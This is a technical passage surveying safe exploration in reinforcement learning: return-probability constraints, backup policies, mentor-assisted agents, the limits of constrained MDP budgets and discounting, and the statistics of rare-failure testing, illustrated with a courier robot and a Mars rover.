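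Requiring a certain return would be too strict, because there is nearly always some tiny chance of a fatal accident. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore let the user choose a probability. The agent has a belief $\beta$, a probability distribution over possible transition models $P$. It leaves a home state $s_0$ under an exploration policy $\pi_o$ until somebody recalls it at a random time $T$, and then switches to a return policy $\pi_r$. The exploration policy is safe if some return policy satisfies

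$$\mathbb{E}_{P \sim \beta}\big[\Pr\nolimits_P(\text{reach } s_0 \text{ after } T \mid \pi_o, \pi_r)\big] \ge 1 - \delta$$

Here $\delta$ is the permitted chance of being stranded. (The paper itself uses $\delta$ for the required probability of return.)

A list of safe states and actions can't define safety, because safety depends on how often the agent uses them. A courier that walks along a ledge once is still able to return with probability 0.99, but after a hundred walks that probability falls to 0.37. The action "walk along the ledge" is therefore neither safe nor unsafe by itself.

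A robot may also be unable to return even when every possible model contains a way back. If the way home is the upper path in one model and the lower path in the other, and the wrong path is a dead end, a robot that doesn't know which model is true may choose the wrong path and get stuck.

The agent also cannot plan with the average model. Suppose a gate on the way home is either always open or always locked, with equal probability. The average model treats uncertainty about which case is true as randomness in the outcome of each attempt. Each attempt then succeeds with probability 1/2, so a robot that keeps trying will eventually get through. In reality, the robot is stuck forever with probability 1/2.

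Deciding whether any policy meets the requirement is NP-hard, so Moldovan and Abbeel enforce a stricter condition that is easier to compute. They first find the best policy for returning in the average model, with a penalty on every transition whose probability is uncertain. They then solve a constrained MDP in which the agent explores as much as it can while a lower bound on its chance of returning stays above $1-\delta$. The penalty can make the method too cautious. In one example where the way back is blocked in one case out of five, the method estimates twice the true risk.

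### Exploring Mars without getting stuck

The method was tested on a simulated rover crossing a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, using real terrain data. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater and never get out. The table shows how much each rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain (measured as entropy) in 15,000 steps.

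| Required probability of return | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| 0 (ordinary exploration) | 3,214 |

The rover without a safety requirement learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. Planning with the average model did about as badly, even with a required probability of 0.98. Safety and performance didn't conflict in this case, although the rover still learned more when it could accept more risk, and it couldn't explore at all when the required probability was 1. These results come from one stretch of terrain.

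The 0.98 guarantee also applies to each plan separately rather than to the whole expedition. The algorithm replans after every step, and in the published pseudocode each plan uses the rover's current position as its home. The risk that the rover cannot return to its original starting point can therefore build up.

### Fatal transitions and backup policies

In *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues call a transition fatal if its reward is below a threshold $\tau$. A state is supercritical if no policy starting from it can guarantee avoiding a fatal transition, as when a car is too close to a lorry to brake in time. A state is critical if some policy can still guarantee this, but at least one action is fatal or leads to a supercritical state. All other states are safe.

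One example is a simulated gas turbine. More fuel produces more power, but above half of the maximum fuel level, a damaging hum in the combustion chamber grows at every step. Arriving at a fuel level of 0.9 with a humming level of 3 earns a reward of 2.9, while the best policy averages 1.17. But this state is supercritical, because even if the controller cuts the fuel as fast as it can, the next three rewards are 1.9, 0 and −3.6, and the last is below the threshold of −1.

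The agent needs two things to explore such a plant. A safety function estimates the lowest reward that will follow an action if the agent then plays safe. A backup policy takes over in unfamiliar states and leads the plant back to a known safe area. An existing controller can often do this job. Otherwise the agent can learn a backup policy from recorded data with the rule

$$Q_{\min}(s,a) = \min_{s'} \min\Big[r(s,a,s'),\; \max_{a'} Q_{\min}(s',a')\Big]$$

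This maximises the lowest single reward still to come, whereas Heger's worst-case rule concerns the lowest total.

In two experiments, the agent explored large parts of the state space without a fatal transition and collected data good enough to find optimal or near-optimal policies. It explored less when its backup policy was learned from 324 recorded transitions of a teacher, because that policy was less safe and made more actions look dangerous.

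"Fatal" here means severe, not permanent. In the simulation, the hum dies down once the fuel level is below half, so the turbine can return to normal operation after a fatal transition. A definition of safety based on the ability to return would therefore allow that transition.

### What a return requirement gets wrong

As the turbine example suggests, a requirement to return in general permits any harm that doesn't prevent a return, and it rules out permanent changes that hurt nobody. A courier that knocks down a pedestrian still meets the requirement if it drives back to the depot. But if the state records whether the parcel is on board, the requirement rules out delivering the parcel, because the courier could then never return to its starting state.

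A separate safety constraint deals with the pedestrian. Like the definition of safety used by Kim and colleagues, *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) combines the two requirements, so the agent may travel out and back only through safe states. To find the states that allow a return, the algorithm starts with a home set, adds every safe state from which one action leads into that set, and repeats. Being able to return is different from being able to stay safe forever, since a rover on the flat floor of a crater may be safe indefinitely but have no way back.

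The transitions in that calculation are deterministic. For random transitions, *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020) relies on a return policy that never leaves the set and has a non-zero probability of returning from every state in it. This is enough in a finite set because the agent can keep trying.

The parcel is harder to handle. The designer can make deliveries acceptable by defining home as "at the depot, with or without the parcel", but someone then has to decide which permanent changes matter, which takes the same kind of judgement as writing a cost function.

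Some researchers try to train agents to learn from experience which actions are reversible. *Learning to Undo* (Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, 2025) describes an earlier measure by Grinsztajn and colleagues, based on the order in which states occur. If a broken vase always comes after a whole one, breaking it is probably irreversible. The measure can mislead when the agent rarely varies its behaviour. If the agent always opens a door and never closes it, opening the door will also seem irreversible. Sorstkins and colleagues instead estimate the probability $\Phi(s,a)$ that the agent gets back to state $s$ within $K$ steps after taking action $a$, and subtract $\lambda(1-\Phi(s,a))$ from the reward.

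The method also includes a rollback, which returns the agent to its previous state after a step that turns out badly. On CliffWalking, a small grid task with a cliff, the method reduced falls by more than 99.8% and raised the average return by 55%. In the ablations, the rollback was the critical component. It works because a simulator can restore an earlier state, which isn't possible for a robot that has fallen off a real ledge. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about mistakes that are actually irreversible.

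### The Heaven or Hell problem

All of these methods require some knowledge of where actions lead. Without it, no amount of caution is enough to rule out an irreversible mistake. Suppose an agent must choose between two untried actions. One leads to a reward of 1 at every later step and the other to a reward of 0, and the agent can't switch afterwards. The agent can't observe any difference between them before it chooses. Plaut and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem, and *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* contains an earlier version, also with a heaven and a hell.

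No learner can guarantee success here. Suppose the agent chooses the first of two actions with probability $p$, and consider two environments that differ only in which action leads to Heaven. Over $T$ steps, the agent earns $pT$ on average in one and $(1-p)T$ in the other. The smaller of these is at most $T/2$, while an agent that knew the environment would earn $T$. So for every learning rule there is an environment in which the agent loses, on average, at least half of the possible reward, however long it runs. In an ordinary learning problem, the agent would lose one step to a wrong first choice and learn from it, but here it cannot reverse that choice.

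Refusing to act doesn't help either. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a version in which one action keeps the agent where it is, earning a reward of 1 per step, and the other sends it into a trap. If the agent doesn't know which action is which, it has no safe default.

### Three ways out

Some algorithms assume that errors are recoverable, either because the environment is ergodic or because the agent can be reset. Kosoy notes that these algorithms eventually enter every trap they encounter, because part of their exploration is random.

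A subtler version of this assumption is built into "asymptotic optimality", which requires only that an agent's performance approach the best it could still achieve from wherever it has ended up. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) acknowledges that an agent that walks into an inescapable hell counts as optimal, since every action there is equally bad.

Even this undemanding standard is dangerous to pursue. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that an agent that is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment will, with probability one, either be destroyed or lose the ability to destroy itself. They count losing that ability as incapacitation because a capable real-world agent could normally destroy itself. The theorem assumes that no strategy can secure near-maximal reward forever in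 the true environment.

The proof uses the fact that, for anything the agent has tried $n$ times, it can't rule out a computable environment in which one more try brings maximal reward forever. To be optimal in those environments too, it has to keep trying everything indefinitely. If some sequence of actions destroys the agent with probability at least $\varepsilon$ each time, its chance of surviving $n$ attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which goes to zero. The theorem doesn't bound the time until destruction, so an agent might do useful work for a long time first. But the result is still a reason against treating this kind of optimality as the goal of safe exploration.

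One way to avoid catastrophes is to give the agent prior knowledge, such as a known safe policy, as in Shi and colleagues' work on per-step limits, or a full description of the dangerous actions. Kosoy argues that this knowledge usually exists, at least for tasks that people can already do. Getting it into the algorithm is difficult because much of it is intuitive and hard to write down.

In Kosoy's method, the agent can hand a decision to an advisor who never enters a trap and takes the best action with at least some small probability. The agent has a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the advisor. It takes an action itself only if the advisor might also take that action under every hypothesis the agent still considers plausible. If the discount factor makes the agent look about 10,000 steps ahead, then, ignoring constants, its total loss is on the order of 1,000 and it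 asks for help about ten times. The constants grow quickly with the number of hypotheses.

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores only by letting a mentor act, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor and stops deferring to them. They prefer this to having the mentor only veto dangerous actions, because a complicated and disastrous sequence of actions may never occur to a person. That person would not carry it out, but might also fail to recognise it when a machine begins it.

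### Survival as a product

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, make survival itself the objective. Let $\mu_t(s_t,a_t)$ be the probability that the agent avoids catastrophe at step $t$, given that none has happened before. Its chance of getting through all $T$ steps is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(s_t, a_t)$$

Each factor in the formula is already conditional on survival so far, so accidents at different steps need not be independent. Regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus the agent's. The agent never observes these probabilities, because one sees only whether a catastrophe happened. It can only ask the mentor what to do in the current state.

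Theorists are normally satisfied if total regret grows more slowly than $T$, so that the average loss per step goes to zero. For survival this is far too weak. Suppose the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent adds a total risk of $R$, spread evenly over the steps. Its chance of survival is then

$$\Big(1 - \frac{R}{T}\Big)^{T} \approx e^{-R}$$

If the total added risk $R$ is $\sqrt{T}$, the average risk per step goes to zero as the number of steps $T$ grows. But with 10,000 steps, $R$ is 100 and the agent has practically no chance of surviving. Even if $R$ stays at 1 however long the run is, the agent survives only 37% of the time. For the chance of survival to approach 100%, $R$ has to go to zero.

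This is possible even though risk can only accumulate during a run, because the requirement compares runs of different planned lengths. An agent that knows it must last for a million steps can follow stricter rules from the start than one that must last for a thousand.

### A safe mentor is not enough

The agent also needs some way to apply advice beyond the exact state in which it received it. Plaut and colleagues call their assumption local generalisation. If $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, then for any two states $s$ and $s'$,

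$$\big|\mu_t(s, \pi^m(s)) - \mu_t(s, \pi^m(s'))\big| \le L\,\lVert s - s' \rVert$$

In words, following the mentor's advice from a similar state is almost as safe as following the advice the mentor would give in the current state. The constant $L$ sets how quickly that advice becomes less safe as the distance between the two states grows.

Their first theorem is that if the mentor's policy can be anything, an agent that asks the mentor for help on a vanishing share of steps has a worst-case regret that approaches 1, the largest possible value. Such an agent can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe even if the mentor is perfectly safe.

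In the proof's construction, each state is a random number between 0 and 1, and there are two actions. The range is divided into many equal sections, and knowing the right action in one section doesn't help the agent predict it in the next. The wrong action is harmless at the edge of a section and slightly risky in the middle. With a million steps, 1,000 questions, 31,623 sections and $L = 1$, the agent never asks about at least 96% of the sections, so it has to guess there and is wrong about half the time. Each mistake has no more than a 1 in 63,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, but the agent makes nearly half a million of them, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 2%.

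### What makes the mentor's advice learnable

The mentor in that example follows a different rule in every section. The positive result assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that isn't too complex. One measure of complexity is the VC dimension, the largest number of states to which policies in the class can assign two actions in every possible combination. For the courier, the class might be "take the ledge only if the wind is below some speed", with the speed unknown. Its VC dimension is 1, because under no such rule would the courier take the ledge in a stronger wind but avoid it in a weaker one.

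With a finite VC dimension, the theorem also requires that states don't concentrate too heavily in a small region. Otherwise an adversary could keep presenting wind speeds near the limit. The states can be arbitrary if the Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure of richness, is finite.

The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor's answers, which limits how many mistakes it makes. Before it acts, it also finds the nearest earlier state in which the mentor chose the same action. If that state is too far away, it queries the mentor instead, which limits how dangerous any one mistake can be. As a result, the total added risk and the share of steps on which it queries the mentor both go to zero as the planned run gets longer.

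In this model, the agent's only aim is to avoid catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues extended the result in 2025 to MDPs with rewards, irreversible transitions and no resets. They compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned on a separate run from the same start, so an agent in Hell loses reward relative to the mentor for every step that the mentor would have spent in Heaven. An agent that goes astray loses at most 1 unit of reward per remaining step, so if the total probability of going astray is $R$, the expected loss is roughly $RT$ at most. When $R$ goes to zero, this loss grows more slowly than $T$. The stricter survival guarantee therefore also produces an ordinary guarantee on reward.

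The extension needs similar states to have similar transition probabilities under the same advice. With $n$ numbers describing a state, both the regret and the number of questions are at most of order

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Over a million steps, this comes to questions on about 3% of steps when $n = 1$ and 53% when $n = 10$. With ten numbers, halving that share takes a run about four million times as long. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest that starting with recorded data could reduce the number of questions.

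The assumption about similarity is probably the hardest to meet. Risk often changes abruptly between nearby states, as when a robot moves a centimetre and goes over a drop. The 2025 paper gives the example of two spots on an X-ray, one of 3 mm and one of 3.1 mm, and argues that if the risk of cancer jumped at 3 mm, a good representation would treat them as dissimilar. The agent needs only a reliable measure of its distance from the nearest state it has asked about, not the representation itself. But that measure has to reflect where the risk jumps, which is much of what the agent was supposed to learn, and the theorem assumes that the measure is perfect.

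The guarantee is also only as good as the mentor. A mentor who takes the ledge on every trip has a 37% chance of surviving 100 trips, and a courier that copies this mentor exactly has the same chance of surviving and zero regret.

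## Why satisfying a constraint can still allow irreversible harm

Few agents have a mentor to ask. Most train with a cost signal and a limit on it, and such an agent can satisfy its constraint and still destroy something irreplaceable. The argument for this has six premises, three about how designers usually write the constraint and three about what anyone knows about the harm. Each premise has a reply, though some replies are much better than others.

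### A positive budget treats violations as repeatable

A budget of one fall per 200 trips makes sense if the owner can replace the robot after each fall. If there is only one robot and a fall destroys it, falling at that rate leaves it an 8% chance of completing 500 trips.

The owner can respond by setting the budget near zero. For a 99% chance of surviving 500 trips, the probability of a fall per trip must be at most $1 - 0.99^{1/500}$, or about 0.00002. A fall has a cost of 100, so the budget per trip must drop from 0.5 to 0.002. The courier may then take the ledge on about one trip in 500.

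This works because the long way is safe. If every route carried a risk of one in 10,000, no policy would meet the budget, and the owner would have to either accept a 5% chance of losing the robot over 500 trips or make fewer deliveries. The right budget also depends on the length of the robot's working life, which a per-trip limit does not account for.

### Averaging over episodes presumes resets

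The next episode can start only if somebody puts the robot back at the depot. This takes no effort in a simulator, but *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) points out that resetting a physical robot often takes human effort, and that a failure may leave the robot in a state from which it cannot continue its plan.

A designer can drop the assumption by modelling failure as an absorbing state, which the agent never leaves. Geibel and Wysotzki do this in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*. After the agent enters an error state, its next transition leads to an extra absorbing state with no further reward or cost. That transition costs 1 and all others cost 0. Like the flag that records a first violation, this makes the undiscounted expected cost equal to the probability of failure, so an ordinary budget of $\delta$ limits that probability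 to at most $\delta$.

The courier's owner can treat all 500 trips as one trajectory and set $\delta = 0.01$. The robot may then walk the ledge on only one trip. The best plan is to do this on the last trip, because a fall then loses no reward from later trips.

Some learning algorithms use a similar device. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) trains a special discount factor that in effect makes violating states terminal, so the predicted cost should never exceed that of one violation. *MESA* (2021) describes risk estimates that learn from the target

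$$c_t + \gamma\,(1-c_t)\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big]$$

where $Q$ is the current risk estimate and $c_t$ is 1 in a violating state. The factor $1-c_t$ removes everything after the first violation. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) instead adds up unsafe states without discounting and calls the expected sum the probability of failure. That is correct only if the first unsafe state ends the trajectory.

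An absorbing state can also stop a cost budget from constraining the policy. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) converts a tolerated frequency of dangerous actions into a discounted budget, $0.1/(1-0.99) = 10$. If the first dangerous action ended the trajectory, the total cost could never exceed 1, so even a policy that was certain to fail immediately would stay within the budget. It would also stay within Safety Gym's budget of 25.

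### Discounting shrinks late harm

With a discount factor of 0.99, a catastrophe at step 500 has $0.99^{500}$, or 0.7%, of the weight of an immediate one. In the deterministic setting of Massiani and colleagues, the discounted risk of a policy is $\gamma^{t_f}$, where $t_f$ is the time until it fails. A 1% limit on this risk therefore allows a policy that is certain to fail, as long as it takes at least 459 steps, which is about nine seconds for a robot that makes 50 decisions a second.

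Discounted risk is the probability that the agent fails before the episode ends at a random time. For this robot, the episode lasts two seconds on average. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a random horizon to interpret a discounted chance of success, and the same interpretation applies to failure.

For a budget of zero, the discount factor makes no difference, because $\gamma^{t_f}$ is zero only if the agent never fails. With a positive budget, one fix is to leave cost undiscounted, but this can make learning harder. Geibel and Wysotzki warn that their algorithm may oscillate when it discounts reward but not risk. They suggest learning with discounted risk while checking the policy against the true, undiscounted risk. In their grid world, this produced the same policy as learning with the true risk.

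Mestres and colleagues also kept a discount factor below 1 because it worked better in practice. When they constrained the failure indicator directly, learning tended to stall, possibly because the signal is so sparse. They instead charge for each unsafe state and set the budget so that, without discounting, the probability of failure is at most $\delta$. With discounting, their theorem guarantees only

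$$\Pr(\text{failure}) \le \delta\,\kappa(\gamma), \qquad \kappa(\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{(T+1)(1-\gamma)\,\gamma^{T}}$$

Their humanoid robot makes 50 decisions a second in ten-second episodes, so $T$ is about 500. At $\gamma = 0.999$, $\kappa$ would be 1.3, and a nominal limit of 1% would guarantee an actual limit of 1.3%. At $\gamma = 0.99$, $\kappa$ would be about 30, and the same nominal limit would guarantee an actual limit of only 30%. A designer can restore the guarantee by dividing $\delta$ by $\kappa$, but this makes the constraint more conservative. The trained robots were much safer than the bound guarantees.

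Without the discount, the designer must also specify how long the agent will run. If each decision carries an independent one-in-a-million risk of failure, a robot that makes 50 decisions a second has an even chance of failing within four hours and is certain to fail if it runs forever.

### A constraint covers only the harms its cost signal records

Suppose the long way passes through a greenhouse, and the courier leaves the door open on a frosty night, killing the plants. If the cost function records only falls and scrapes, the trip has zero cost, so it satisfies every kind of limit on that cost.

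The designer can broaden the cost signal, either by listing more harms or by learning costs from human judgements, as Ray and colleagues suggested. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that such a list could be complete. It states conditions under which virtually any objective defined by outcomes leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe, and specifying a safe objective would take a prohibitive amount of information. The result concerns objectives, but a cost function that covered every catastrophic outcome would probably need a similar amount. The paper also gives conditions under which limiting the agent's capabilities, which doesn't require a better cost function, averts catastrophe and still lets the agent do valuable work.

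Another reply is to penalise the loss of options, so that nobody has to name each harm. Let $R(s)$ be the set of states the agent could still reach from $s$. The penalty could be proportional to the number of states in $R(s_{\text{idle}})$ but not in $R(s')$, where $s'$ is the state after the agent's action and $s_{\text{idle}}$ is the state if it had done nothing. Once the plants die, the agent can no longer reach any state with live plants, so leaving the door open incurs a penalty even though no one thought of the greenhouse.

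This catches some unlisted harms, but it can catch damage to the plants only if the model represents them. Like a requirement to return, it discourages handing over the parcel and misses harm that leaves every option open. Doing nothing is also a poor baseline for a car in the fast lane of a motorway.

### Learning a cost from violations requires violations

*MESA* describes risk estimates trained on transitions labeled by whether they violated the constraint. If the data contain 100 trips along a ledge and no falls, the natural estimate of the ledge's risk is zero. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* deliberately overestimates the probability of failure, which keeps the agent more cautious while it explores. That should make failures rarer, but the agent probably still needs some examples of failure to tell what is dangerous from what is merely unfamiliar.

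The usual response is to get the examples from another source. A simulator can produce crashes without real damage, but Wang and colleagues note that how much these crashes can prove depends on how well the simulated conditions cover the real ones, and that models of a scene may miss rare objects. Demonstrations can teach the agent a safe route, but if the demonstrators always take the long way, their data don't show how dangerous the ledge is. An adviser who knows the danger can tell the agent about it.

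An agent without an adviser might decline to act when it is unsure. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that sees an input and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits, for a reward of at most 1 with no lower limit. If every input is far from anything the agent knows, the agent has no safe way to explore, and its average loss cannot shrink to zero. The model also assumes that abstaining is always safe, which is not true of every problem. A courier can decline a trip at the depot but not halfway along the ledge, and in the Heaven or Hell problem neither action is known to be safe.

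### Rare events resist measurement

A clean test of 59 trips was enough for 95% confidence in a limit of 5%. For a limit of one failure in a million trips ($p = 0.000001$), the same calculation gives the number $n$ of clean, independent trips that the owner needs:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p} = 3{,}000{,}000$$

A fleet of 200 robots that each make one trip a day would need 41 years to complete three million trips. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million trips. Even a robot ten times safer than required has a 26% chance of at least one failure in three million trips. The factor of 3 grows with the desired confidence. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) uses factors from 2.99 to 9.21, with the highest for 99.99% confidence.

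Kalra and Paddock concluded in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that autonomous vehicles would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability. *Certified Control* (2021) cites a figure of 275 million miles without a fatality for 95% confidence that their fatality rate is below that of human drivers. Driving those miles on public roads exposes people to the risk that the test is meant to measure.

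The calculation also assumes independent trials. If three million trips consist of 3,000 layouts that the robot repeats identically 1,000 times each, they count as only 3,000 trials, and the owner can bound the failure rate only at one in 1,000. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) allows for correlation and finds that a test record with some failures can eventually justify more confidence than one with none, probably because failures are evidence that the tests aren't all repeats of each other.

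*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 post on a system-safety mailing list, emphasises that prior beliefs matter too. Suppose a vehicle fails on either one in ten million trips or one in 100,000. After 100,000 clean trips, an owner who began 50% sure of the lower rate should be 73% sure of it, while one who began 90% sure should be 96% sure.

### What rare-event methods can and can't do

Engineers can reduce the number of trials by making failures common in a simulator and then correcting for it. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) considers a policy for a four-legged robot that fails 3.6 times in 10,000 runs. Ordinary testing would need about 280,000 runs to see 100 failures. Importance sampling draws scenarios from a more dangerous distribution $q$ and estimates the failure rate as

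$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} W_i\, I_i, \qquad W_i = \frac{p(s_i)}{q(s_i)}$$

where $I_i$ is 1 if run $i$ fails, and the weight $W_i$ compares how likely scenario $s_i$ is in reality and in the test. If a one-in-a-million gust topples the courier, the simulator can produce that gust on a tenth of runs and give each fall a weight of 0.00001. A thousand runs then contain about 100 falls and estimate the rate to within about 10%. Ordinary sampling would need about 100 million runs to see as many falls.

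The method works only for hazards that the test makes more common. If a loose paving slab also topples the robot once in a million trips, and the simulator leaves it at that rate, a thousand runs will almost certainly miss it, and the estimate will be half the true rate. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) examines a problem with three failure regions, one of which adaptive methods can easily overlook. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) adds guarantees for finite samples and evaluates how much of the failure region the tests cover. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) reports that the efficiency of importance splitting, which copies simulated runs as they get closer to failure, depends strongly on the thresholds at which it copies them.

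*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) finds dangerous scenarios by learning from the failures of related but less robust agents. In humanoid control and simulated driving, the method found catastrophic failures and estimated their rates in minutes to hours instead of days. It relies on the final agent failing in roughly the same situations as the less robust ones.

Choosing a policy is harder than testing one. In *Safe Start*, Lam and Meesena (2026) minimise $f(x) + w\,p(x)$, where $f$ is the average loss of decision $x$, $p$ is its extreme risk, and the weight $w$ is roughly one divided by the risk of the best decision. They describe a "curse of circularity", in which efficient sampling requires knowing where the best decision fails, but finding that decision requires efficient sampling. They prove that adapting the sampling as the algorithm runs isn't always enough to overcome this.

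In one example, Lam and Meesena search for an extreme quantile of a normal distribution, such as the value that one draw in 100,000 exceeds, which is about 4.3. Above this target, the slope of the objective is at most 1, so the search moves steadily. At zero, the slope is about −50,000, so a small step size makes the search very slow and a larger one sends it far past the target. Lam and Meesena therefore start from a decision that is already about as safe as the best one. With this "safe start" and efficient sampling, the number of samples grows less than exponentially as the event becomes rarer.

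The theorem assumes randomness that a computer can simulate, a convex objective, efficient gradient estimates, and risks that decay exponentially. Neural network policies generally don't satisfy the convexity assumption. Someone also has to find a safe starting point, just as safe exploration needs a known safe policy.

### How much of the argument survives

A constrained MDP can limit the chance that a robot is ever ruined, which is what an owner with only one robot needs. It does this with an absorbing failure state, undiscounted cost and a budget below 1 for the robot's whole working life. The objections about budgets, resets and discounting therefore don't refute the constrained MDP.

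The objections do apply to common practice. Benchmarks usually reset the agent after every episode and allow many violations, and many algorithms give later ones less weight. Passing such a test may show that an agent limits gradual damage, but not that it avoids irreversible harm.

The other three objections are more serious because a designer cannot use a formula to find out which harms exist, where they occur or how often. Simulators, advice and rare-event methods help only as far as somebody already knows enough to build the simulator, give the advice or choose the scenarios. If an engineer replaces an average budget with a stricter constraint but keeps the same incomplete cost signal, the new constraint still does not cover the harms that the signal omits.

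### What each notion would need

A constraint applied at every step prevents irreversible harm only if its cost function marks the states from which recovery is impossible and the agent stays among states from which it can remain safe forever. If ruin is always possible, however unlikely, no such states exist, and the designer has to limit the probability of ruin instead.

A chance constraint needs to cover the agent's entire lifetime, since a limit per step or per trip lets risk accumulate. It also needs a separate limit for each kind of irreversible harm. Otherwise, the loss of a robot and the death of a pedestrian count as the same violation.

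A high-confidence guarantee ensures a low overall chance of ruin only if both $\delta$ and $\zeta$, the permitted probability that learning returns an unacceptable policy, are small. The overall chance can be as high as about $\zeta + \delta$, so 95% confidence in a one-in-a-million limit still allows a 5% chance of ruin. If $\zeta$ must also be one in a million, the clean test grows from three million trips to about 14 million.

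Risk-sensitive objectives lose most of their advantage when the only cost is ruin. The total cost is then 0 or 1, so every risk measure depends only on the probability of ruin, $p$. A CVaR limit below 1 becomes an ordinary limit on $p$, as it did for rare falls from the ledge, and a variance limit allows certain ruin because the variance is then zero. These measures still help when catastrophes differ in size, if the designer can estimate the far tail of the cost distribution. The trained policies in Tetteh and Fleming's experiments failed to control that tail even for ordinary costs.

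For worst-case robustness to protect against a hazard, the uncertainty set must include models in which the hazard occurs, and each model must have a failure state with a cost.

Safety during learning requires a single limit on the total risk from training and deployment. If the owner accepts a 1% chance of losing the robot and training on the real ledge carries a 0.6% chance, about 0.4% remains for the finished policy. A limit on the finished policy alone is enough only if training can't cause real harm.

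If an agent is required to preserve a way back to its home state, that state must stay the same throughout the agent's life, because resetting it at every step lets the risk of being stranded build up. The requirement also needs a separate limit on injuries and other harms that don't prevent the agent from returning. An agent that asks for help needs a mentor who recognises the danger and a similarity measure for detecting when old advice no longer applies.
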